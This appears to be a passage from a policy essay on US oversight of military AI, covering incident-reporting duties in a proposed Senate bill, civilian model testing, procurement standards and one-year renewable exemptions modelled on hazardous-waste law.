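In October, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to put AI rules in the annual defense bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026). This year's bill met opposition for reasons unrelated to AI. The House passed it 216 to 212 on July 22, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). On November 12, Democrats were still trying to remove a section on weapons technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, *Democrats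 push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026).

The insider-threat bill, from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would use the Pentagon's buying power to raise standards. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to report a national-security incident, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying model behavior within seven days. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

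These duties could make civilian products safer too, because a company that had to report stolen or misbehaving models to one customer would probably watch for them everywhere. The German lawyer Anke Allenhöfer argues more broadly for such purchasing rules in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), proposing that governments exclude bidders whose systems can't comply with the laws of war and favor those whose systems are easier to audit. If several large buyers did this, manufacturers might build all their products to the same standard. Allenhöfer accepts that purchasing can't replace durable law. Allenhöfer is also lead counsel at a defense technology company, which may gain from such preferences.

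The weakness of the Banks–Gillibrand bill is that its reports would go to the Pentagon. If civilian testers and regulators didn't also get them, the Pentagon would know more than they do about how frontier models fail, and its advice would be harder to challenge. Sending copies to CAISI, with classified details removed where necessary, would fix much of this problem.

Other proposals focus on developers and don't settle which agency should be in charge. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and allied groups asked for binding standards set by the government instead of companies, along with mandatory independent audits. An NSA-run system could meet the demand for government standards. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) describes a plan with mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing. Whether such a plan would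 limit defense customers depends on who appoints the testers.

On October 13, Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, made more specific requests. They asked the White House to give CAISSI enough money and expertise to keep up with frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They also wanted CAISSI and the Energy Department's laboratories to be able to test models independently, with help from qualified private testers. Rounds chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel and had helped protect the military's radar band, so support for civilian testing isn't limited to the Pentagon's critics.

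The letter has no legal force. One of its two recipients was the director of national intelligence, who chairs a White House task force on AI. To turn it into a safeguard, Congress would have to give CAISSI a legal right to test models and publish unclassified results, and a budget the White House couldn't easily withhold. A statute can also help a defense customer, as the 2025 ban on auctioning the radar band did, so its effect depends on which committee writes it.

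### Exemptions that expire

The best protection against an overly broad exemption is to limit it to a particular use and require renewal. US hazardous-waste law lets the president exempt a federal facility from a requirement when doing so is in the country's paramount interest. Each exemption lasts at most a year, and the president must report it to Congress.

Workers at a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51, tested this arrangement in the 1990s when they sued over the burning of toxic waste there. In 1995 President Clinton exempted the site from having to disclose classified information under the waste law, but not from the rules on handling waste. The public could learn of the exemption and what it covered, but the secrecy helped to defeat the workers' lawsuit. Later presidents renewed the exemption every year. An expiry date forces officials to make a decision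 but doesn't ensure that they consider it carefully.

An AI law could use the same design. An intelligence agency searching camera footage for a terrorist suspect might get a one-year exemption from publishing how its software works, but it would still have to test how often the software matches the wrong face. As under the EU's AI Act, the exemption would not cover using the same software for ordinary police work.

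The White House's June memorandum already limits its waivers for AI vendors to one year. Congress could extend that limit to exemptions from safety rules and require agencies to report the exemptions to congressional committees as well as the White House. Agencies could also be required to publish the number of exemptions each year. An inspector with a security clearance could then examine a sample of the renewals and tell the committees how many were still justified.
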